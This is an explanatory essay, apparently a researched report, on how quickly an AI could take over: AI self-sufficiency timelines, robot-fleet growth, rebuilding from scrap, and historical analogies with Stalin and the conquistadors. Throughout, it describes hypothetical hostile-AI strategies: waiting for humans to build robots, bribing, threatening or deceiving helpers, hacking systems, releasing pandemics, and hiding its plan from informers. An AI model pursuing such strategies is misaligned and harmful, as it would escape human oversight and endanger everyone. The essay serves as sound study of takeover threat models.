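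Whether a friendly AI could stop a hostile one depends on how close the rivals are. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson disagreed, because both the takeover and the spread of defences take years of physical construction, so six months is a small delay by comparison. He was using the critics' claim that a takeover would be slow to argue that defence could work. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean strike in the story, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple, and that defenders would do better if powerful AI took longer to arrive. He would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to delay that company by more than three months.

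At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, judged that several companies were competing for the lead. Its newer scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. That would satisfy Kokotajlo's condition about distance, but not the one about trust. Finnveden thought that if all the leading AIs were misaligned, they would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Another participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans against the others for a larger share. A third replied that humans could not enforce such a bargain, and that the AI would abandon them as soon as it no longer needed them.

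## How long would it take AI to stop depending on human labour?

An AI that wiped out humanity today would soon stop running, because people supply its electricity, chips and repairs. Replacing people would probably take much longer than killing them. Without exotic technology, somebody would have to build machines in ordinary factories to do every job the AI's survival depends on, which makes this the slowest part of a takeover. An AI might take control before that work is finished, but it would still need people.

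### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wanted a milestone that left less room for argument than artificial general intelligence, because people could not agree on whether that had already arrived. Her definition covers the AI systems and their chips, power supply, factories and robots, which together must be able to keep producing more copies of the AI indefinitely.

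To do without human labour, AIs would first have to keep themselves running. Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power grid and the data centres. For a while the AIs could multiply without new hardware, by making their code more efficient or training smaller versions of themselves. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. In the long run they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

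Ability alone is not enough to meet this definition. Suppose an AI could run power stations through robots, but people still ran them. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects the gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, workplace habits or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not will by early 2036.

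### The case for ten years and the case for fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks that is far too soon. He debated the question with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in 2026. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His median estimate was fifty years.

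Lee expects that, after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities, it will take another ten to twenty years before 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones are at work. He based this mainly on his reporting on simpler robots. Six years earlier he had watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus, and they worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, the human labour the robots still need and thin profit margins held them back. He also pointed to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build up its fleet.

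Both of his examples are consumer services on public streets, where regulators and customers can slow their rollout. Chip factories and data centres have fewer such obstacles, as Cotra had argued in her newsletter. But robots that break down too often aren't worth buying for a chip factory either.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about what limits present humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the problem is more their brains than their bodies, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make use of existing robots. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they have no data from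 which a robot could learn. She added the usual reply, that self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar, and that robots might likewise combine several kinds of sensor.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), concludes that clumsy hands can do skilled work under competent control. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

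That makes durability the more serious objection. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee argued that nobody will find a robot worthwhile if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. Factories therefore prefer simple machines bolted to the floor, with people to bring them parts and repair them. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest, so AI would still depend on humans in a highly automated economy.

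Lee then asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that no manual contains, such as the setting that prevents a fault in a particular machine. Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI systems on this kind of work by then, because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become better at learning unfamiliar jobs, so that it could study the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

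Lee was not sure that chip makers would profit from replacing workers with robots. They would save some salaries, but their factories might not run much faster, and he assumed that most of the routine tasks there are already automated. Collier replied that a shortage of trained people is one reason chip production is hard to expand in America. Cotra added that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he doubted that robots would solve the shortage if it is a shortage of expertise that nobody has written down.

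His thought experiment counts most against a plan in which the AI kills people early. An AI that could wait might keep the experts at work until it had learned what they know, so tacit knowledge is more a reason to expect a long preparation phase than a reason the plan must fail. Collier pointed out that although chips attract enormous investment, the chip industry depends on thousands of more ordinary components that nobody has much incentive to automate, a problem that patience alone does not solve. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do this work. She expects them to gain many physical skills at around the same time, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions together from very broad training.

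Cotra's forecast also covers a route that does not involve ordinary robots. She thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to put a low upper limit on the probability of this. These machines would be an exotic technology, so her probability of AI becoming self-sufficient without such technology must be lower than her headline figure, though she did not say by how much.

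### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, which she thinks may be more relevant to policy. In this scenario, a population of AIs depends on a thousand unskilled people. They wear head cameras and earpieces through which the AIs tell them what to do, so none of them needs to know how a chip factory works. Lee agreed that, in theory, AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can cheaply do everything people do. He hoped the people would not put up with it.

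But Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she meant millions of robots, with a few thousand people to do what the robots could not. Lee still disagreed, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. People cut timber, climb telephone poles and wriggle through crawl spaces to connect cables. A robot may do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest.

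Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the true figure is 30 million, 300,000 people would still be needed after machines took over 99 per cent of the work, and 3,000 after they took over 99.99 per cent. Lee described the same kind of gap at Waymo, whose software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. The comparison supports Lee's view on timing, but it also suggests that the number of people needed could fall well below tens of millions long before it reaches thousands.

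The number of people AI depends on matters because a few thousand are easier to coerce or recruit than tens of millions. Without a map of the whole supply chain behind AI, Cotra's estimates and Lee's are both guesses. Cotra would like somebody to make that map, count how many people could die without affecting the supply chain, and track the figure over time.

### How long would it take to build the robots?

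Suppose an AI controls 10,000 useful robots and needs 100 million. The fleet must grow by a factor of 10,000, which takes about 13.3 doublings. That would take about 13 years if the fleet doubles every year, or about 3.3 years if it doubles every three months.

The doubling time has by far the largest influence on the answer. The total time is proportional to the doubling time but grows only logarithmically with the number of robots needed. An AI that needed a billion robots instead of 100 million would have to wait for only 3.3 more doublings, and one that needed ten million would wait for 3.3 fewer.

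The calculation also ignores wear. If each robot lasts a year on average, a fleet needs about 2.4 times as many new robots to double in a year as it would if robots never broke. If each lasts a week, as in Lee's example, it needs about 76 times as many, and almost all the robots the factories made would replace broken ones.

Present growth lies between the two cases in the example. Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots rose from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Shipments therefore doubled about every six months, and 13.3 doublings at that pace would take seven years. TechNode cites a forecast of much slower growth, from 60,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 a year by 2030. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects a similar figure for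 2030. These forecasts imply that shipments will double about every 16 months. If that rate continued and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million around 2039.

Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have been too cautious so far. In January 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese firms to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, and by the end of June it had raised its forecast to 28,000 and then 50,000 (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). But such fast growth from a small base may not last, and Lee would object that these robots are not yet the kind that matter.

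Their current uses support him. Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses. That makes about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses, so the 10,000 useful robots in the example may be a generous starting point. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, presumably because it counts shops and visitor attractions as commercial. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, which bring the nine-month total to over 38,000. Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth, while factories and warehouses were still testing the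 robots.

Robot installation in factories can speed up quickly once it begins. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot took about four months to get its first factory workstation running, but only one to two weeks for each later copy, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot also plans to supply robots for packaging and testing chips. But the company said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that a working prototype, mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". Lee made much the same point about sidewalk robots.

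### How fast could a robot economy grow?

Robots also need steel, electricity and chips, so a robot fleet cannot outgrow the rest of industry for long. Several researchers have asked how fast industry as a whole could grow in what they call an industrial explosion, when machines build more machines without waiting for human workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek found that, in a wide range of models, fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically even if machines did no research.

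Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and chips replaced its workers, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that if all output went into expanding capacity, the economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build factories. He assumed 2017 production methods and no new inventions. Today's economy grows far more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

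This growth rate applies to an economy already made up mostly of heavy industry and robots. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* he estimated about five years if the country put 13 per cent of its output into the automated sector, and about twelve if it put in only 0.1 per cent. The number of robots would at first grow much faster than the economy, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, because existing factories would help build them.

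That contradicts Lee's expectation of ten to twenty years between a good prototype and mass use. It does not contradict his doubts about when the prototype will arrive, because Binder assumes that AI can already do all the work that people do. After Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a reader made the related criticism that Binder's results show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is.

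Binder considers the case in which some tasks are hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good reply to the concern that such tasks would limit economic growth, but an AI that wants to survive without people would still depend on them for the remaining tasks.

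Chips may be another limit. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that the most advanced chips could hold everything else back, because the industry is very complex and slow to add capacity. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so extra spending could make up for the delays. Someone else suggested that older types of chip would be easier to produce in quantity than the newest ones. Binder had not studied the chip industry in detail and acknowledged that the tables might hide a bottleneck there.

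Binder's fastest estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, in which he designed a solar power system to reproduce itself as quickly as possible. Most of the material in a normal solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels need to last only one year, so they can be very thin. A system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the factories and construction delays, it could double in about 16 days. Across his designs, the doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain.

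In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI could think of only this public example of someone working out what a specific technology would require if AI labour were abundant. But the 16 days apply only to the power system, and they assume plenty of robots and a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Cheap power alone would achieve little in Binder's own model. With present methods and factories running at full capacity, his automated economy doubles in about seven months. If energy were free, doubling would still take five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit it even more, since they have longer supply chains.

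| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 13.3 doublings | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments, past year (TechNode) | About 6 months | 7 years | The early pace continues |
| Humanoid shipments, forecast to 2030 (TechNode) | About 16 months | 17 years | Demand grows as forecast, then keeps growing |
| A fully automated economy with 2017 methods (Binder) | About 1 year | 13 years | AI can do every job, and all output goes into growth |
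| A minimal solar power system (Binder) | About 16 days | 7 months | Robots are abundant and no other industry holds it back |

Plans for machines that copy themselves are older than the present debate, and enthusiasts have often been careless with the arithmetic. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes "auxons", solar-powered robots that would dig up desert soil, refine it and build more of themselves. The colony would start at the size of a football field, double every six months and supposedly cover North America in ten years. But twenty doublings in ten years would bring it to about 5,600 square kilometres, slightly less than Delaware, and covering the continent would take about sixteen years.

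Some of the fastest proposed routes rely on biology. A contributor to the forum page *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and imagined merging masses of such creatures into large biological robots that would build factories. Epoch AI regards such comparisons as weak evidence, since they prove only that some physical things can double quickly. Robots grown from insects would also be an exotic technology, so the proposal doesn't apply to a low-tech takeover.

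### Who would build and pay for it?

By most of these estimates, an AI without exotic technology would need years to become self-sufficient, even after it had the necessary skills. This supports the critics' second step, that accumulating resources takes a long time and needs people. Their third step, that the process leaves signs, follows less easily, because much of the work is already happening in public.

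China's government supports humanoid robots under its 2026–2030 five-year plan (Fortune, 2026), and Shanghai's official website advertises their use in factories. Unitree, one of the largest manufacturers, is profitable and has sold shares on the Shanghai stock exchange. Samsung is putting 19 trillion won, or about $14 billion, into robotics, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026). These investors are seeking revenue, and governments industrial strength. Binder expects heavy investment once AI can do the work, and Cotra relies on the same motives in predicting that the AI industry will automate itself.

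Robot factories would multiply whether or not an AI was preparing a takeover, so their growing number would be a poor warning sign, whether this took three years or thirteen. A hostile AI could wait while people built what it needed, or give them honest advice on building it faster.

People might not know when they were no longer needed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do most of the physical work and humans do odd tasks, so that nobody can tell how replaceable the last workers are. The slow growth of the robot economy would still give people more time to make AI trustworthy, even if they suspected nothing.

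Governments can also slow the build-up. The United States, for example, has banned imports of Chinese humanoid robots over fears about data security. Binder doubts that restrictions could stop an industrial explosion altogether, because the profits would be enormous and production could move to any state or country that allowed it.

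## Could an AI take over before it can support itself?

An AI might be able to take over before building a robot economy, in which case the time needed to build one wouldn't delay the takeover. An officer who seizes a capital in a coup usually doesn't know how to run its power stations, but he doesn't need to, because the engineers keep going to work. An AI could rely on people in the same way. Or it could kill people early and build a workforce to replace them afterwards, if enough machines survived to start with.

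### Three durations

People who call a takeover slow or fast may be timing different things, since some mean the preparation phase and others mean the final strike. Anyone hoping to stop a takeover needs to know how much time passes between the AI's first hostile act and the point of no return. In *AI 2027*, the takeover lasts years if measured from Agent-4's first sabotage to the killing, but only months if measured from that sabotage to the point of no return.

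The critics' second step, that accumulating resources takes a long time, is about the preparation phase. It doesn't settle the third duration, because an AI could pass the point of no return in the first month of a ten-year build-up.

It is therefore a mistake to plan around the day AI visibly rules the world, as Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He was thinking partly of careers, since someone who expects AI to be in charge by a certain year might choose work that produces results just before then, when it is too late to help.

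He gave three hypothetical examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build and release their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. AI might take years to conquer the world after that, but nobody could prevent it. In the second, many weaker AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep AIs out of powerful positions. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but political factions use it and might make public debate so tribal that no government or AI company takes the risk seriously.

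None of these examples requires an AI to have done anything hostile, so the point of no return can come before the first hostile act. People who watch only for hostile acts would then have no warning. But the examples are hypothetical, and the third is weaker than the others. Kokotajlo dates the takeover to when people who work on AI risk can no longer do much to reduce it. They might reach that point while a government could still switch the systems off, perhaps after a frightening accident.

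Kokotajlo added that influence over the future might fade over several years, and may already have begun to. One reader thought the loss really is gradual and any single date is only an approximation. If so, the warning window has no sharp end, and noticing a sign late is still useful, though less useful than noticing it early.

Another reader doubted that AIs would seek political control, because politics is slow and self-replicating machines would be more useful to them. Someone replied that political change can happen in weeks or months, which might suit an AI that needed resources and security while its abilities were still growing. An AI without exotic technology would have more reason to use politics, because it would have to wait longer for machines that could run without people.

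### Could an AI rebuild from scrap?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends a sudden-takeover scenario that most of his colleagues have abandoned. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of algorithm, more brain-like than today's language models, and estimates that over 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect it to come from language models instead. He guesses that the new kind of AI could match a person while running on about one gaming graphics chip. Its progress from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, and possibly almost no time.

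Byrnes believes AIs could wipe out humanity and rebuild after very little preparation, because he expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He notes that AIs could also take a slower route, in which they gain power, let the world build chips and robots for a few decades until they no longer need human labour, and only then kill everyone.

A critic who challenged him in the comments thought much of the disagreement over speed came down to logistics. Without nanotechnology, an AI would need long supply chains and would have to gather chips and robots before it could fight. The critic allowed that some technology might remove this problem but expected it to take at least a year of real-world experiments, because laboratories can't go through millions of failures as easily as AIs did when learning board games.

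Byrnes granted, for the sake of argument, that exotic nanotechnology does not exist, but still thought a superintelligence could earn or steal a fortune within days or weeks and break into nearly every computer system in the world. Its copies could then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people to get their help, mainly in stopping anyone from building a rival and in releasing new pandemics. If the grid failed, he thought the AI could rebuild from one chip wired to a solar panel and one remotely controlled robot, provided the robot could scavenge for parts and build more robots. He expected the AI to have many such chips and robots.

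The critic answered that those machines depend on modern industry too and would stop working within weeks or months without it. An attack that disabled humanity would also end the trade that supplies chips and spare parts. The critic guessed, without a supporting calculation, that unless AIs had automated the economy first, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production, because they would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone.

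Byrnes then reduced the question to a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots. He asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can last 30 years, and graphics chips reportedly last for decades. The AI could find more chips in nearby houses and far more in data centres, and each would run another copy of it. One robot could repair the other. The AI would need a long time to get a chip industry running, but it would be under no time pressure. It could also choose simple methods that are too slow for today's market, such as drawing circuits with electron beams, and make up for the slowness by using warehouses full of machines.

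The critic replied that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He conceded that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and wire. The critic, who had missed the assumption about the solar panel, then agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from nothing, though painfully and slowly.

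The concession matters because, if a handful of machines can start an economy, the AI can strike first and do the long build-up of robots afterwards. Two robots that doubled their number every year would need about 25.6 years to reach 100 million, which is just within the life of the solar cells. If each doubling took eighteen months, they would need 38 years, and the AI would have to make new panels before then.

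But Byrnes's thought experiment begins after the most difficult part. He said that everyone suddenly dying was not necessarily realistic. A real attack would probably leave survivors, and a few of them could destroy two robots and a solar panel with hammers. The robots would also have to be much better than today's. Byrnes cited student-built machines, costing about $20,000, that can vacuum and cook under remote control, but building another robot out of scrap is much harder than cooking a meal. He also admitted that he had not thought very hard about how a superintelligence would proceed in the first few weeks.

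The critic was right that an AI that needs large data centres would stop when the grid did, so it would have to replace the workers before destroying the economy. The critic expected automation to take months or years, and the estimates of how long AI would take to stop depending on human labour mostly point to years. Byrnes and the critic were partly describing different AIs, since Byrnes's needs hardly any computing power and the critic's needs the kind of infrastructure that AI companies use now.

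Another commenter argued that inefficient versions of a new algorithm would appear before efficient ones. The commenter expected somebody to use a far larger cluster to train a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. In that case, the first AI able to attempt a takeover would probably depend on the grid, and its developers would have some time to see what it could do. Byrnes, however, thought early versions would do nothing impressive that language models couldn't already do, so nobody would take much notice.

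They also disagreed about how quickly an AI could gain power once it had the ability. Byrnes borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities nobody has used yet, such as profitable trades, badly secured chips and people nobody has manipulated or protected from manipulation. Christiano has suggested that trustworthy AIs could use these up before a hostile one arrives. Byrnes's reply depends on his forecast of a jump from useless to superintelligent AI within two years, which he says would create new opportunities much faster than weaker AIs could use them up.

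### The Stalin comparison

Byrnes also asked why people should expect to stop an AI that was gaining power when they had failed to stop Joseph Stalin, who became dictator with ordinary human abilities. Anyone could have said in advance that Stalin's colleagues would imprison him if he tried to seize power by foul means, but they didn't.

The critic answered that Stalin was willing to wait. He was already General Secretary, he made and broke alliances when it suited him, and he turned to large-scale violence later. He also inherited a working state, so he never had to build a civilisation. The critic thought a successful AI takeover would probably look much like this.

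The history supports both Byrnes and the critic. Stalin rose slowly, becoming General Secretary in 1922 and defeating the last of his main rivals only in about 1929. His rise was also visible, and Lenin had urged the party in writing to remove him from the post, but its leaders kept him. Byrnes's example counts against the belief that people who see a bid for power will stop it. The critic's reply shows that this bid took years even for someone who started near the top. An AI would start without an office, but it might get the equivalent in less than seven years if people were eager for its advice.

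### A fast conquest in full view

In March 2020, Kokotajlo described three faster examples, all conquests from the early sixteenth century, as counterexamples to a simple model of AI takeover. In that model, an AI starts in one laboratory with very little, so it can win only with godlike intelligence or technology that makes it stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés allied with people who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and governed through him. By July 1520 the city was in revolt, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They returned for the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 99 per cent of the army was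 local.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised to come in peace, then ambushed the emperor at their meeting. He ruled through the emperor for months, and later through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

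These men arrived openly. The Aztec emperor was wary of Cortés but received him anyway, and the Inca emperor let Pizarro approach. The local rulers misjudged what so few strangers would dare to do. The critics' third step, that there are plenty of signs, held in these cases, but their fourth, that people understand the signs, did not.

Kokotajlo's short talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. In March, he had sketched an AI version in which people with AI advisers fight people without them. The people with advisers win, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them against those who don't.

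The conquests were quick partly because the Spaniards took over states that already worked. A participant in the discussion of the talk explained that the Spaniards at first spoke none of the local languages and left most native power structures in place, collecting tribute and labour through the existing elites. Capturing an emperor gave them power over millions of people almost at once, and Spain extracted enormous wealth within a generation. But the conquerors could still lose that power, and secure control took much longer. Cortés lost the capital about a year after landing, the Spaniards needed until 1572 to complete their dominance of Peru, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

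A sceptic in another discussion of AI risk answered this sort of comparison by pointing out that the Europeans arrived with guns and steel their home countries had already made. If they had landed without modern tools, they would have needed decades to make guns or metal tools from scratch. The conquests therefore show how fast a small group can win once its preparation is over, but not how long the preparation takes, which in this case included generations of mining, shipbuilding and metalwork. Soldiers are also self-sufficient in a way that an AI is not, because they can live on local food and recover from wounds, while an AI needs a chip factory to replace its chips.

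Kokotajlo agreed that technology helped explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico but doubted that it was enough. He did not think 500 local warriors would have succeeded if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and gone home. He credited the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributed to their experience of earlier conquests. Kokotajlo argued that an AI might not need new physical technology if it had better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people.

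This partly answers the sceptic. An AI would not have to make its own weapons, factories and computers, because the world is already full of them, though they all have owners. It would have its software from the first day, as the Spaniards had their swords, but it would still need somebody to hand over the drones or a way to steal them. The comparison with the Spaniards fits best where people have already given an AI access to such things.

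Several readers also objected that European infections, above all smallpox, explained the American conquests better than cunning did. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, and that it also struck his allies. He argued elsewhere that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would have left the conquerors facing a society a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand. A critic answered that losing nine people in ten destroys the chain of command, so a society loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength. The disease objection most weakens the example of Pizarro, because the epidemic had already thrown the empire he met into civil war. Afonso had no help from disease, but he took ports rather than empires, so he gained control of fewer people than Cortés or Pizarro, and he had more support from home.

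Three conquerors are a small sample, and Kokotajlo picked them because they succeeded. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He had also warned in his first essay that he was not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI. But the cases do show that it is possible to take over a large society without first becoming stronger than it.

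### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI that ruled people could rely on existing staff to run the power stations, but it would need enough officials and soldiers to obey it or the people who front for it. Byrnes's critic described how AIs might hijack the modern economy, wait while people automate their own jobs, and attack once they can support themselves without people.

A takeover has to be irreversible, though, and the people who supply an AI's electricity can cut it off. They would have to act together, while the AI might be reading their messages, paying their wages and choosing what news they see. Some human dictators have ruled for decades despite depending on their subjects in the same way. Unlike a dictator, an AI doesn't grow old, and it could add robots every year of its rule, so that a refusal to work would hurt it less.

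An AI's rule could therefore become irreversible if its subjects lost the ability to organise against it, or if it stopped needing them. The first could happen years before the second, but nobody could be sure it had happened until people tried to resist. Ruling over humans could thus let an AI reach the point of no return sooner, but at some risk, because the AI may have to guess whether a general strike would succeed.

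The minimum length of the preparation phase depends on what the AI needs to keep running and what it intends to do with people. The times in the table are rough judgments based on the arguments above.

| What the AI needs in order to run | What it does with people | What it must have first | Shortest plausible preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres and the grid | Replaces them | Robots for nearly every job behind its chips and electricity | Years |
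| Large data centres and the grid | Rules them | Obedience from those who run its infrastructure and command the armed forces | Months if people already trust it with power, years if they don't |
| A few chips and solar panels | Kills them early | Robots that can build robots, and an attack that leaves no organised survivors | Weeks on Byrnes's assumptions, with decades of rebuilding afterwards |
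| A few chips and solar panels | Rules them | Money, access to computers and human agents | Weeks on Byrnes's assumptions |

Both cases that take weeks depend on a kind of AI that most researchers do not expect. An AI that runs in large data centres, as today's do, could prepare quickly only by ruling over people, and even then most of the time saved would come from authority that people had already given it. An AI that already advised ministers, ran military software and managed the grid would have little left to prepare when it turned against people, while one with no such authority would have to acquire it step by step, as Stalin did.

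## How many people would have to help, and would they give the plan away?

An AI that starts without authority needs people to do what software can't. Somebody has to sign the lease, carry the servers into the building and repair the cooling. Companies need directors, and soldiers expect orders from an officer. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, one person mixing vials was enough. On a low-tech route, people do most of the physical work until robots can replace them. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI.

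Nearly all of the many people involved would be unable to give the plan away because they would not know about it. An electrician who wires a data centre for a company that an AI secretly controls knows where the building is, who paid, and perhaps that the owner never appears in person. If the electrician called the police, they would probably check the company's papers. One of Karnofsky's human allies, who has accepted a promise of better treatment under AI rule, knows what the AI wants and may also know names and addresses, so a call from the ally could end the preparation phase.

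The number of helpers who know about the plan therefore matters much more than the size of the workforce. But some helpers might know only part of the truth. They might know that their employer is an AI but think it only wants to make money, or realise that the work is illegal but assume that they serve a criminal gang. Helpers who don't know about the plan can also work it out. The AI could make this less likely by keeping each task small and dull, but then the workers couldn't tell when their instructions had stopped making sense.

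### An obedient nation

The question of informers came up in 2023 in the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a review of nanotechnology by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. Kokotajlo had imagined a million superintelligences with an obedient nation at their command. titotal asked whether nobody in that nation would tip anyone off, and why the AIs would need nanotechnology if they had some sort of mind control. Kokotajlo replied that he was happy to say more about informers, but first wanted to know whether titotal thought such a nation could build the technology at all. He did not return to the question in that discussion.

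titotal's two questions leave out the ordinary case between free will and mind control. Governments get large numbers of people to keep secrets by paying them, appealing to their loyalty and threatening them with prison. This works imperfectly, so somebody in the obedient nation would probably talk. A foreign government that heard the news would still need a way to stop a hostile country, which might have nuclear weapons. And if the AIs worked in the open, as Kokotajlo allowed, an informer would have less to reveal.

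The second question is a stronger objection to nanotechnology than to takeover. An AI that could make an entire country obey it would already have an army, a treasury and a police force. It might still want nanotechnology to use against everyone else, but it would be much of the way to a low-tech takeover without it.

In 2022 a critic complained that takeover stories by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky took it for granted that an AI could win people's obedience. Leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence, oratory and personal feats, and the critic doubted that an AI could inspire the same loyalty through text or video. It could hire a front man, but then it would depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. It could use bribes and threats, but successful leaders have not relied mainly on these, and the authorities can freeze an AI's money. If it held territory,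 other countries could blockade it. The critic pointed out that Vladimir Putin has far more power than a new AI could easily acquire and still struggles to impose his will. The critic was also unsure where an AI would learn to handle people, since humans need years of practice and many clever ones never become good at it.

A commenter answered that people have often ruled from behind the throne through loyal officials, but admitted that the officials sometimes rebelled. The commenter added that an AI with enough charisma might not need to hide, and gave the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot was sentient. The commenter also expected future AIs to have had practice from reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of people.

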